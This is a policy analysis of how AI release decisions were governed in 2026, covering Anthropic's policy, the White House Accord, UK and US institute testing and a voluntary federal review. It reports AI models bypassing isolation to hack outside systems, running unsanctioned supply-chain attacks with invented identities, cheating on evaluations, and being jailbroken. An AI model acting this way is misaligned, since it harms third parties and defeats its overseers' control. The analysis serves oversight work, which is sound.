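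On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had determined Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold. It added that a crossing was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

The public record covers the company's reasoning fairly well. It includes the model, the threshold and the conclusion, and Anthropic admits its doubts. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a review of the sabotage report on 12 March, about a month after the report came out.

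The company announced the determination as its own, without naming who made it or saying when. Readers can only infer which two executives were responsible from the job titles in the policy.

The determination is also narrower than the decision a military official signs. A finding that a model falls below a threshold establishes which safeguards the company's rules require, but not whether the remaining risk is worth running. Risk Reports under the newer policy come closer to such a decision, because Anthropic must state in them whether the benefits justify the risks. However, each report covers all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models at once, so the company is still not accepting the risk of one version of one model for one group of users.

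### Conflicts of interest

The people who approve a release have a lot to gain from it. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while warning investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests he thinks a listing could make such decisions harder.

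Anthropic sets stricter independence rules for the outsiders who review its Risk Reports than for the people who decide on a release. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, may make the release decision, but he could not serve as a reviewer because he is a co-founder with a stake in the company.

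The case for letting insiders approve a release is that they know the model best and that a disaster would hurt the company as well as the public. Military officials usually want the system they are approving too, but more senior officials decide on the higher risks. In an AI company the decision starts near the top, and apart from Anthropic's rule on marginal risk, a more dangerous model does not need approval from anyone more independent.

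Competition adds to the problem, because a company that loosens its limits to match rivals protects its market position better than it protects the public. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it left room to release a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk".

On 29 September 2026 The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu's one-sentence summary of the story doesn't describe the warnings or include a reply from OpenAI, so it is unclear whether the executives considered the warnings and disagreed or gave them little attention. Either way, they may have acted within the rules, because OpenAI's framework lets its leadership reject safety advice.

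One of the systems that OpenAI's models broke into belonged to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed that the model responsible had bypassed an internal mechanism meant to keep it off the web, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). Because the breach happened while the model was supposed to be isolated, a decision made only at release would have come too late to protect Hugging Face.

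Companies can make internal warnings harder to ignore. Anthropic promises to show each complete Risk Report to at least 200 employees and to let staff report breaches of the policy anonymously. It also says it won't use non-disparagement agreements to keep current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. These measures make it more likely that bad news reaches senior executives or the public, but the same executives still decide what to do about it.

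### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

Companies do sometimes decline to take a risk. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the essay as a sequel to a September essay that called for a slowdown.

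The training delay lasts at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage explaining that Anthropic had decided the next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had at the time. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

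*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment. The move costs money, which makes the announcement more credible than a promise alone.

The episode is good evidence that an internal decision-maker can say no, and can do so before training begins, which is earlier than most proposals for outside approval would apply. It is also evidence of how much depends on the company. The policy lets Anthropic pause or resume whenever it thinks fit. If security and alignment have improved only slightly by January, Anthropic will decide whether that is enough. A competitor that judges the same risk differently can carry on in the meantime.

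Amodei's essay outlines legislation rather than relying on voluntary restraint alone. The legislation has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies, a limit on how fast AI systems improve themselves, and measures to control the overall pace of development.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Later White House statements list SpaceX in place of xAI. The Accord calls for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

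It originally had no dates, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

| Layer | Task | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and use, and prevent unintended hacking | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
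| Internal checking team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Form by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work | Hire by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other three layers and ensure that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards in place for the controls those auditors will examine. The standards are internal, so each company can choose its own. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A board committee could therefore hold its first meeting on compliance before it receives an audit.

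Deutscher notes that several of the measures already existed at the six companies, including controls that have failed to stop malicious activity. The checking team may be more useful, because a team with real authority inside the company could catch problems long before an outside auditor arrives. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes the team as "empowered".

The auditor reports to the board committee rather than to the executives who want to release the model. This is better because independent directors can demand explanations from management and, with the rest of the board, overrule it. But the committee is part of the company, and its directors serve the company. Under the Accord, the committee should make sure that the company fixes the problems auditors find, but the auditor can't veto a release, and the company doesn't have to wait for the auditor's findings.

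The Accord also has no legal force. Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. A signatory that released a model against its auditor's advice would face embarrassment and perhaps hard questions from investors and the White House. Amodei called the Accord "a start", and its text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law later.

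David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, was more satisfied. He said on social media that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, according to Basu. The remark shows where the administration thought responsibility lay, though it is not a legal position. The signatories likewise wrote that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". On the day they signed, neither the government nor the companies described anyone outside a company as accepting the risk of its releases.

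### What an auditor can certify

An auditor's opinion may cover less than readers assume. Anthropic's policy provides for a third party to check about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. The policy limits this check to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a company could pass it in a year when it released a dangerous model, provided the designated people had read the required reports before the release.

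Under the Accord, auditors assess whether the controls work. This bears more directly on the risk, but it does not settle whether the remaining risk is tolerable. An auditor at the invented company Larkfield could truthfully certify that the filter met the company's own limit, but someone would still have to decide whether 50 missed requests a month were too many.

A deeper kind of outside audit reviews the company's reasoning, and METR has carried out several for Anthropic. For a 2025 pilot, METR received unredacted internal material and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. In 2026 it reviewed part of Anthropic's February Risk Report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers saw five passages missing from the public version and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions.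 Outsiders with this access can find errors that readers of the published report would miss, and can report them publicly.

Anthropic's policy requires an external review only when a Risk Report covers a model capable of automating AI research and leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. The Trust can also request a review, and it must approve the reviewers. The company calls the practice an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it.

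The reviewers' comments also arrive late. After the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the report, Anthropic sends it to the board and the Trust. It sends the report to the reviewers within a week of that and asks them for public comments within 30 days. On this timetable, a reviewer could publish a highly critical review five weeks after the decision. Anthropic says it hopes reviews will be finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and that it may later require this.

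Evaluators who work inside a company could shorten the delay. Amodei proposes giving them the same kind of access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some. They could see test results as they come in and question the people who ran the tests. This would give outsiders a much better account of the residual risk than a finished report can. The evaluators would still have no power over the release unless a law or contract gave it to them.

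Under the Accord, companies hire and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who is too strict may lose the client. Anthropic says its reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for revenue. A firm that specialised in auditing frontier models would struggle to meet that condition, because the Accord has only six signatories and few other companies build such models. Larger firms with many other clients would be more independent, but they may know less about how a model can mislead the people testing it.

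The question of who checks the auditors is also unsettled. Desai (2026) raises it in *Schellman CEO*, an article that describes a "giant loophole" in the White House deal. Her company sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from a rule that favoured accredited firms, but the concern is reasonable because, without common standards, a company could choose the auditor with the easiest test. Some standards are beginning to appear. According to Deutscher, the start-up AIUC released a framework for AI safety audits in 2025 with input from several AI companies and more than 250 executives of large businesses.

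In financial auditing, a company's directors are responsible for its accounts, and the auditor only gives an opinion on them. But a listed company that cannot get a clean opinion may be in serious trouble, because securities law requires audited accounts and lenders rely on them. AI auditors would gain similar influence if a law made a satisfactory audit a condition of releasing a model. The law would still have to set a limit on residual risk or authorize the auditor to set one.

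Anthropic says in its policy that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to oversee all the relevant frontier developers and decide which of their safety arguments are adequate, possibly through national regulation. Until then, it suggests that auditors and standards bodies could do some of this work voluntarily. A third party would need legal power to reject an inadequate argument before release to be an external approving authority, because one that relied on the developers' cooperation would only be another adviser.

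## What testing by the US and UK institutes decides

CAISI in the US and the UK AISI test frontier models before release, but the developer decides whether to release a model, whatever the institutes find. Both are government bodies, so unlike the auditors under the White House Accord, they don't rely on AI companies for income. They do depend on voluntary agreements with those companies for access to the models.

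### The agreements

UK AISI is a research organisation inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It is not a regulator, as techUK pointed out in 2024. According to its own publications list, UK AISI had begun testing models before release by February 2024, and in April it agreed to run joint tests with its new US counterpart.

According to MeriTalk, a government technology publication, the US institute (now CAISI) announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The US and UK institutes then published their first joint evaluations, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 in December.

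NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published on 5 May 2026, announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased. The announcement doesn't name the models or give any results. It describes CAISI as the AI industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and research.

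CAISI had also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the Trump administration's priorities. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the new versions "updated MOUs", or memoranda of understanding, which usually create no enforceable duties. Reports had appeared the day before that the White House was considering clearing new models in advance. The agreements CAISI announced provide for evaluation and research, not clearance.

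UK AISI has similar arrangements, including a December 2025 memorandum with Google DeepMind and a collaboration with Microsoft announced on the same day as CAISI's. The two institutes still work together. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed US models in cyber capability.

### A test from start to finish

A test begins when the developer gives the institute access to a model, often a version that the public will never use, with weakened or missing safeguards. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings, which presumably lets evaluators use secret knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks.

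Both institutes concentrate on certain risks. In 2024 the UK institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, described an approach that started with misuse, effects on society and autonomous systems. CAISI, the US institute, concentrates on national security.

Testing methods vary with the risk. In red-teaming, specialists in a threat work through detailed scenarios with the model, as the AI Security Institute explained in a review of its first year. In a human uplift study, which resembles a medical trial, researchers give AI to representative users, such as novices or computer science students, and measure whether it helps them complete a potentially harmful task. For AI agents, which can make long plans and use tools such as web browsers, testers set tasks and watch what the agent does.

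It is hard to say how long a test should last. NIST's announcement sets no minimum testing period, and the voluntary 30-day federal review is a separate arrangement. UK AISI has found that how capable an agent appears depends on how much computing power it may use during a test, and that standard evaluations cap that amount. A test that is short or allows little computing power could therefore miss an ability that a patient attacker with much more computing power would find.

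Testing a model only once, just before launch, also misses some risks. In October 2024 the AI Security Institute suggested testing at intervals over a model's life, for example when a model still in training outperforms the previous best, or when a developer adds new tools after release. Testing during training would catch some of the risks of internal use. CAISI's agreements allow it to assess models both before and after release.

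Experts from several US government agencies may take part in the evaluations and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes on AI and national security. UK AISI withholds some results from the public because they often contain sensitive material, and techUK reported that the institute would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation.

Developers also publish accounts of the institutes' testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) has one section on UK AISI's evaluation of the model's alignment and another on its monitorability (how well people can detect misbehaviour by watching the model's reasoning). UK AISI published its own testing report on 28 September.

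### The disclaimers

UK AISI's evaluations are meant to give governments evidence for deciding whether and how to intervene. The institute wrote in its first-year review that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and added, "We never endorse the safety of a particular AI model."

CAISI's May announcement has no equivalent sentence. The clearest US statement comes from an unnamed official quoted in Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic's Most Powerful AI Models*, who said that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". The official was describing the administration's general position, not only its position on CAISI's tests.

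Individual reports include narrower warnings. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network's designers had reviewed its security and had not deliberately left a way in, but both models solved it. The testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and they warn that the results don't reflect performance with the safeguards on.

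### GPT-5.5 and the six-hour jailbreak

In spring 2026, UK AISI published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that covered the model's capability and its safeguards. To measure capability, the institute had the model attempt simulated attacks on computer networks. GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the multi-step attacks from start to finish. It failed a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which no model had solved at the time.

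These simulations had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A success is therefore stronger evidence of danger to poorly protected networks than to well-defended ones.

The testers also attacked the safeguards meant for the public version, looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting round a model's protections for many different requests. The Decoder reported that they needed six hours to develop one and that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided for the test.

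OpenAI then made several updates to its safeguards. This is the best evidence that testers without a veto can influence a developer, since the institute found a specific weakness and the company responded. If the institute had reported the weakness after launch, OpenAI might have made the same updates, but people could have exploited it in the meantime.

UK AISI showed that an earlier set of GPT-5.5's safeguards failed. It could not confirm that OpenAI's updates worked, because a configuration problem prevented it from testing the final version. OpenAI had to judge for itself whether the new safeguards were good enough. Under MIL-STD-882E, by contrast, engineers check that a safeguard works before an official accepts the remaining risk.

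### GPT-6 Astra and a difference of opinion

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI tested whether the model would attack targets outside the permitted area when asked only to complete a cybersecurity exercise. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the testers used Petri, a tool in which other language models simulate the whole scenario, so the model under test never touched a real system. They also turned off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block unauthorised cyber activity.

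In UK AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). It invented identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects. UK AISI found that Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

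OpenAI reached a more favourable conclusion in its own safety overview, where its alignment evaluations showed that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings may be correct, because UK AISI measured one kind of misconduct in simulated exercises with a safeguard switched off, while OpenAI summarised its own, broader evaluations. OpenAI decided how much weight each result deserved before it released the model.

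The testing arrangements have no obvious procedure for settling a disagreement between the testers and a developer. UK testing is voluntary, and NIST's announcement mentions no duty on developers to delay a release, act on a finding or publish it. The testers can warn the company, brief their own government and publish what confidentiality allows. Another part of government may still intervene, as when the US government suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 after it had gone through testing.

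A company could decline to share its next model with an institute that publishes harsh findings. The Astra report suggests that UK AISI will publish unwelcome results anyway.

### When the test itself causes harm

On 4 August 2026, UK AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations during its cyber tests. It documented 19 such actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

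Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the UK institute's test of Mythos 5. The institute asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice, and the test ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses on its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

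The main published changes in this case were to the testing. UK AISI no longer allows internet access as standard in its cyber tests, and on 1 October it described other security changes and the work that remained. The people affected in July had no say in whether the test went ahead. A future approving authority that tested models itself would create the same kind of risk, which someone would also need to accept.

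### The dispute over UK access

On 9 September, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that UK AISI had not received Anthropic's new model for testing before release. It was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model.

A likely reason became public two weeks later, on 24 September, when Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge of Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico attributed the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

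Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reported that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. A senior official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Anthropic appeared to have complied. When it announced Mythos 5.1, it had said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners.

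There is a reasonable security argument for the request. If a model can find flaws in the software that US agencies use, those agencies have an interest in fixing them before more people get the model. But the UK testers had found a way round GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, and a developer that released a model soon after the US tests would leave the UK testers little time to look for a way round its safeguards.

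The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had since changed its mind. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the report, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). If The Telegraph is right, developers can again give UK AISI early access without going against the administration's wishes, but they still don't have to. Britain had no legal power to demand Mythos 5.1, so a request from another government was apparently enough to keep its testers out.

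### Should the testers approve releases?

One reason not to let testers approve releases is that developers may be more open with people who can't block a launch. A company that gives testers a model without safeguards can expect them to find problems. If it could lose months of sales as a result, it might share only what the law required and have lawyers check every answer. The testers might also become less candid, because an institute that had approved a model would have a reason to play down a hazard it found later.

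Having to approve releases could also slow the institutes' testing. Testers can now report a weakness as soon as they find it, without first settling how much risk the public should bear. The tests also may not be ready to support a decision on release. UK AISI calls evaluation a new science, and in July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Raconteur notes that national institutes use different methods, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have objected to the lack of standardisation between the UK and US institutes.

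These are strong arguments against immediately turning UK AISI or CAISI into a licensing office, but weaker ones against external approval in general. Defence contractors must give hazard data to officials who can refuse their product, and a law could require the same of AI developers. The institutes could also remain advisers while a separate body decided on approval.

Separating testing from approval creates a problem, though, if the public assumes that a tested model has been approved. Business customers can make this mistake even though UK AISI's remit is narrow and, according to Raconteur, shrank further when the institute changed its name. Disclaimers don't help people who skip them. For example, someone who reads only the contents list of OpenAI's system card for Astra will learn that a government institute evaluated the model, but not that the institute saw the model attack simulated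 software projects.

### The five questions applied to the institutes

The answers are nearly the same for both institutes.

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Power | No | Testing is voluntary, and the developer decides on release |
| Statement | Partly | The institutes produce their own findings, but often about a model without its safeguards |
| Decision | No | Neither institute has to approve or refuse a release |
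| Answerability | No | The institutes answer for the quality of their tests, and not for the risk of the release |
| Voice | No | Nobody at either institute has a mandate to consent for the people at risk |

Better testing could improve the answer to "Statement" more easily than the answers to the other questions. If an institute tested the final version with its safeguards on, as UK AISI tried to do with GPT-5.5, it would know much of what an acceptor needs to know, except who will get access.

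## What the voluntary US federal review provides

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a voluntary government review, before release, of models with advanced cyber capabilities, meaning an ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The review supplements CAISI's testing agreements with developers. The order gives the government no power to refuse a release, and the White House has kept the detailed rules private.

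### What the order says

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up the review.

The agencies had to develop a classified benchmark for measuring a model's cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides whether a model is covered after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may not know in advance how close its model is to the threshold.

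The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Thirty days is a maximum, so a company that offered three would still meet the order's terms. The order counts back from the release to partners and doesn't mention a public release date, although press reports often describe the period as a wait before public release.

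The developer and the government jointly choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can better secure critical infrastructure. Elsewhere the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models, and it sets up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute patches. The review therefore mainly gives defenders a head start before a release that the developer has already planned.

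Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The disclaimer applies only to that section. Section 5 preserves the powers other laws give federal agencies, so the government could still use export controls against Anthropic's models ten days later.

### The abandoned May draft

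Trump had planned to sign an earlier version in May. That draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials wanted to cut that to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis. Trump called off the signing at the last minute, reportedly after several technology executives objected. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). On 21 May, according to binarybreakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026), he also said he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead".

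The length of the review was probably one of the aspects he disliked, because little else changed. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the signed text as nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. The two notable differences BGR found were the shorter review and a new consulting role for the secretary of commerce, whose department includes CAISI.

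### The August framework

The order left the practical rules to a "voluntary framework". A White House official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* said the agencies completed it by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

On 4 August officials went over the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. The text may not have been final, since Forlini (2026) called it the "current draft" in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* and reported that attendees had discussed a further event.

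Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from people briefed on the meetings, whose accounts appear in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

| Subject | Reported or stated in the order | Secret or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks | What those two phrases mean, and the benchmark threshold |
| Reviewers | Officials from across the administration, with no single office in charge | Who settles a disagreement among them |
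| Security | High-security storage and detailed access logs | Whose employees face limits on access |
| Early access | The developer and the government choose partners together | Who the partners are, and whether foreign governments qualify |
| Participation | Voluntary | Which companies take part, and on what terms |

The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, and reportedly says that nothing in it restricts them after release. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that this distinction will be harder to defend if open models approach the cyber abilities of closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself. The need for a decision before release is also greatest for open models, because their release can't be undone.

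Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to their public form. Reviewers would then be more likely to see the safeguards that users will encounter. CAISI often tests models with those safeguards removed. But such a review comes too late to address most of the risks of internal use.

Nolan says the limits on employee access might apply to the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would restrict internal use for up to 30 days, a significant protection. But the order calls for rules on "insider-risk" when the government holds a model, so the limits may instead apply to government employees.

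The White House official told Axios that the framework was unclassified, but that the administration wouldn't necessarily "broadcast" it. There is a good case for keeping the benchmark secret, since the tests might reveal which attacks worry the government most. That reasoning doesn't obviously extend to procedural rules, such as who conducts a review and what happens when it ends.

In September, more than two dozen organisations asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy could entrench the largest AI companies. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that the signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group, to Public Citizen, a consumer group. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that the administration had largely left smaller and open-source developers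 out of the preview. However, Forlini's sources saw some smaller companies at the August meeting.

The non-profit Protect Democracy went to court on 1 September to enforce a freedom of information request for the review's text, participants and legal authority, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders didn't know, including which models the framework covers and whether participating companies may share models with foreign governments.

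### Is the review a licence in practice?

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the review has become a licensing system in practice. He writes that no single step created a licence, but together the steps let the administration decide what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when it can be released to the public.

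Conner's argument depends on what companies expect to happen if they refuse a request. In June the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and two weeks later OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner regards the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every later release. Companies that saw it may not feel free to refuse a review, even if it is called voluntary.

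People with quite different politics have reached similar conclusions. In June, before the framework existed, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the programme an involuntary preapproval regime. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours light regulation, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. Heath's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) makes a related legal criticism, that the order relies on broad executive discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking.

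The administration says the review is voluntary, as the order's disclaimer states, and an unnamed official has said that companies alone decide the timing and scope of releases. But a source familiar with the discussions says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Law firms have noticed this pressure too. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form", and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider leaving room for the 30 days in their release schedules.

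Conner is persuasive about the pressure but less so about its link to the framework. The government acted against Anthropic about seven weeks before the agencies finished the framework, so the action can't have been punishment for refusing to follow it. Conner allows that the action may have been legitimate. It is also compatible on paper with the disclaimer in the order, which doesn't restrict powers under other laws, though Conner sees a stark contradiction between the two. A better test of his claim would be how the government responded to a company that released a covered model without the review.

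Even if Conner is right, informal pressure does not amount to risk acceptance. If a reviewed model later causes harm, officials can say that the company chose to release it. The secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner gives the example of an administration that secretly grants one political party early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the other.

### Releases from August to December 2026

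The administration hasn't disclosed which companies take part, so it is difficult to tell which releases went through the review. In the *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), Protect Democracy alleges that new frontier models "are moving through the secret review process now". It is suing to obtain the records that could confirm this.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, seems an obvious candidate. It was the first model that OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that it could potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing after determining that the model could reach that level, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It released Astra first to a limited set of organisations, with paying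 customers due to follow within days, and kept the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers.

This staged launch resembles the sequence in the executive order. But OpenAI also has commercial and safety reasons to start with a small group, and the known reason for the slowdown is the company's own finding. It is not established whether federal officials reviewed Astra under the framework or helped choose its first users.

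The evidence is somewhat better for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's work with the US government on extending access to more partners fits the order's provision for choosing partners jointly. The White House also had a policy of testing new models before UK AISI did, which suggests that federal testing was routine by September. This evidence doesn't establish that an official approved Mythos 5.1 or accepted its remaining risk.

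For any other release that autumn, a statement by the developer or the government would be the best evidence of a review. Their silence wouldn't show that no review took place, because the framework is private.

### A release under the order, step by step

Suppose a fictional company, Larkfield, builds a new model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Like Larkfield's earlier model, it could also help someone make a dangerous pathogen.

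| Step | Must anyone outside Larkfield say yes? |
|---|---|
| 1. Larkfield asks the government whether the model is covered | No. Larkfield may choose not to ask |
| 2. The NSA director decides whether it is a covered frontier model | Only to the designation, which is not permission to release |
| 3. Larkfield gives the government access for up to 30 days | No. Larkfield may offer less time or none |
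| 4. Officials examine the model | No. The order doesn't require them to approve it |
| 5. Larkfield and the government choose trusted partners | The order expects cooperation but has no rule for a disagreement |
| 6. Larkfield releases the model to the partners | No |
| 7. Larkfield releases the model to the public | No |

On day 20 the officials discover that the model can break into software used by hundreds of hospitals. They ask Larkfield to wait another month while the supplier writes a patch. Larkfield has good reasons to agree, including its reputation and the fear of an export-control order. But if it refuses, nothing in Executive Order 14409 prevents the launch. The launch can also go ahead if the officials find the flaw too late or never reply.

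### The five questions applied to the federal review

The voluntary federal review gives officials no power to block a release. An official who wanted to block one would need authority from another law, and even if such a law existed, that wouldn't make this review a decision under it.

The voluntary federal review only partly meets the need for a statement of the remaining risk, at best. Reviewers can examine the model, perhaps in nearly final form, and may learn a great deal about its cyber abilities. But the order doesn't require the developer to give them a written account of that risk, and the unpublished framework may or may not call for one.

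The review fails on Decision because the 30 days can end without anyone in government approving or refusing the release.

The review also lacks answerability. The order makes the NSA director responsible for deciding which models are covered, but various officials reportedly share responsibility for the wider review, with no lead office. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government or its officials. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to move oversight to a civilian agency, told Nolan that the work should happen where it "can be seen and questioned".

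Hospitals and banks may benefit as trusted partners, since they could repair their systems before attackers get the model. But the release doesn't require their agreement, and nobody represents the patients and customers who depend on them.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which helped organise the September letter, calls the framework the only federal check on models before deployment, although CAISI also tests some models by agreement. The review may also be limited to cyber capability, which is all that the order's benchmark measures. The reported reference to "national security risks" might extend the framework to biological weapons, but without a definition outsiders cannot be sure. If the review covers only cyber capability, reviewers under the order could thoroughly examine the hacking skills of Larkfield's model without considering whether it could help someone make a pathogen.

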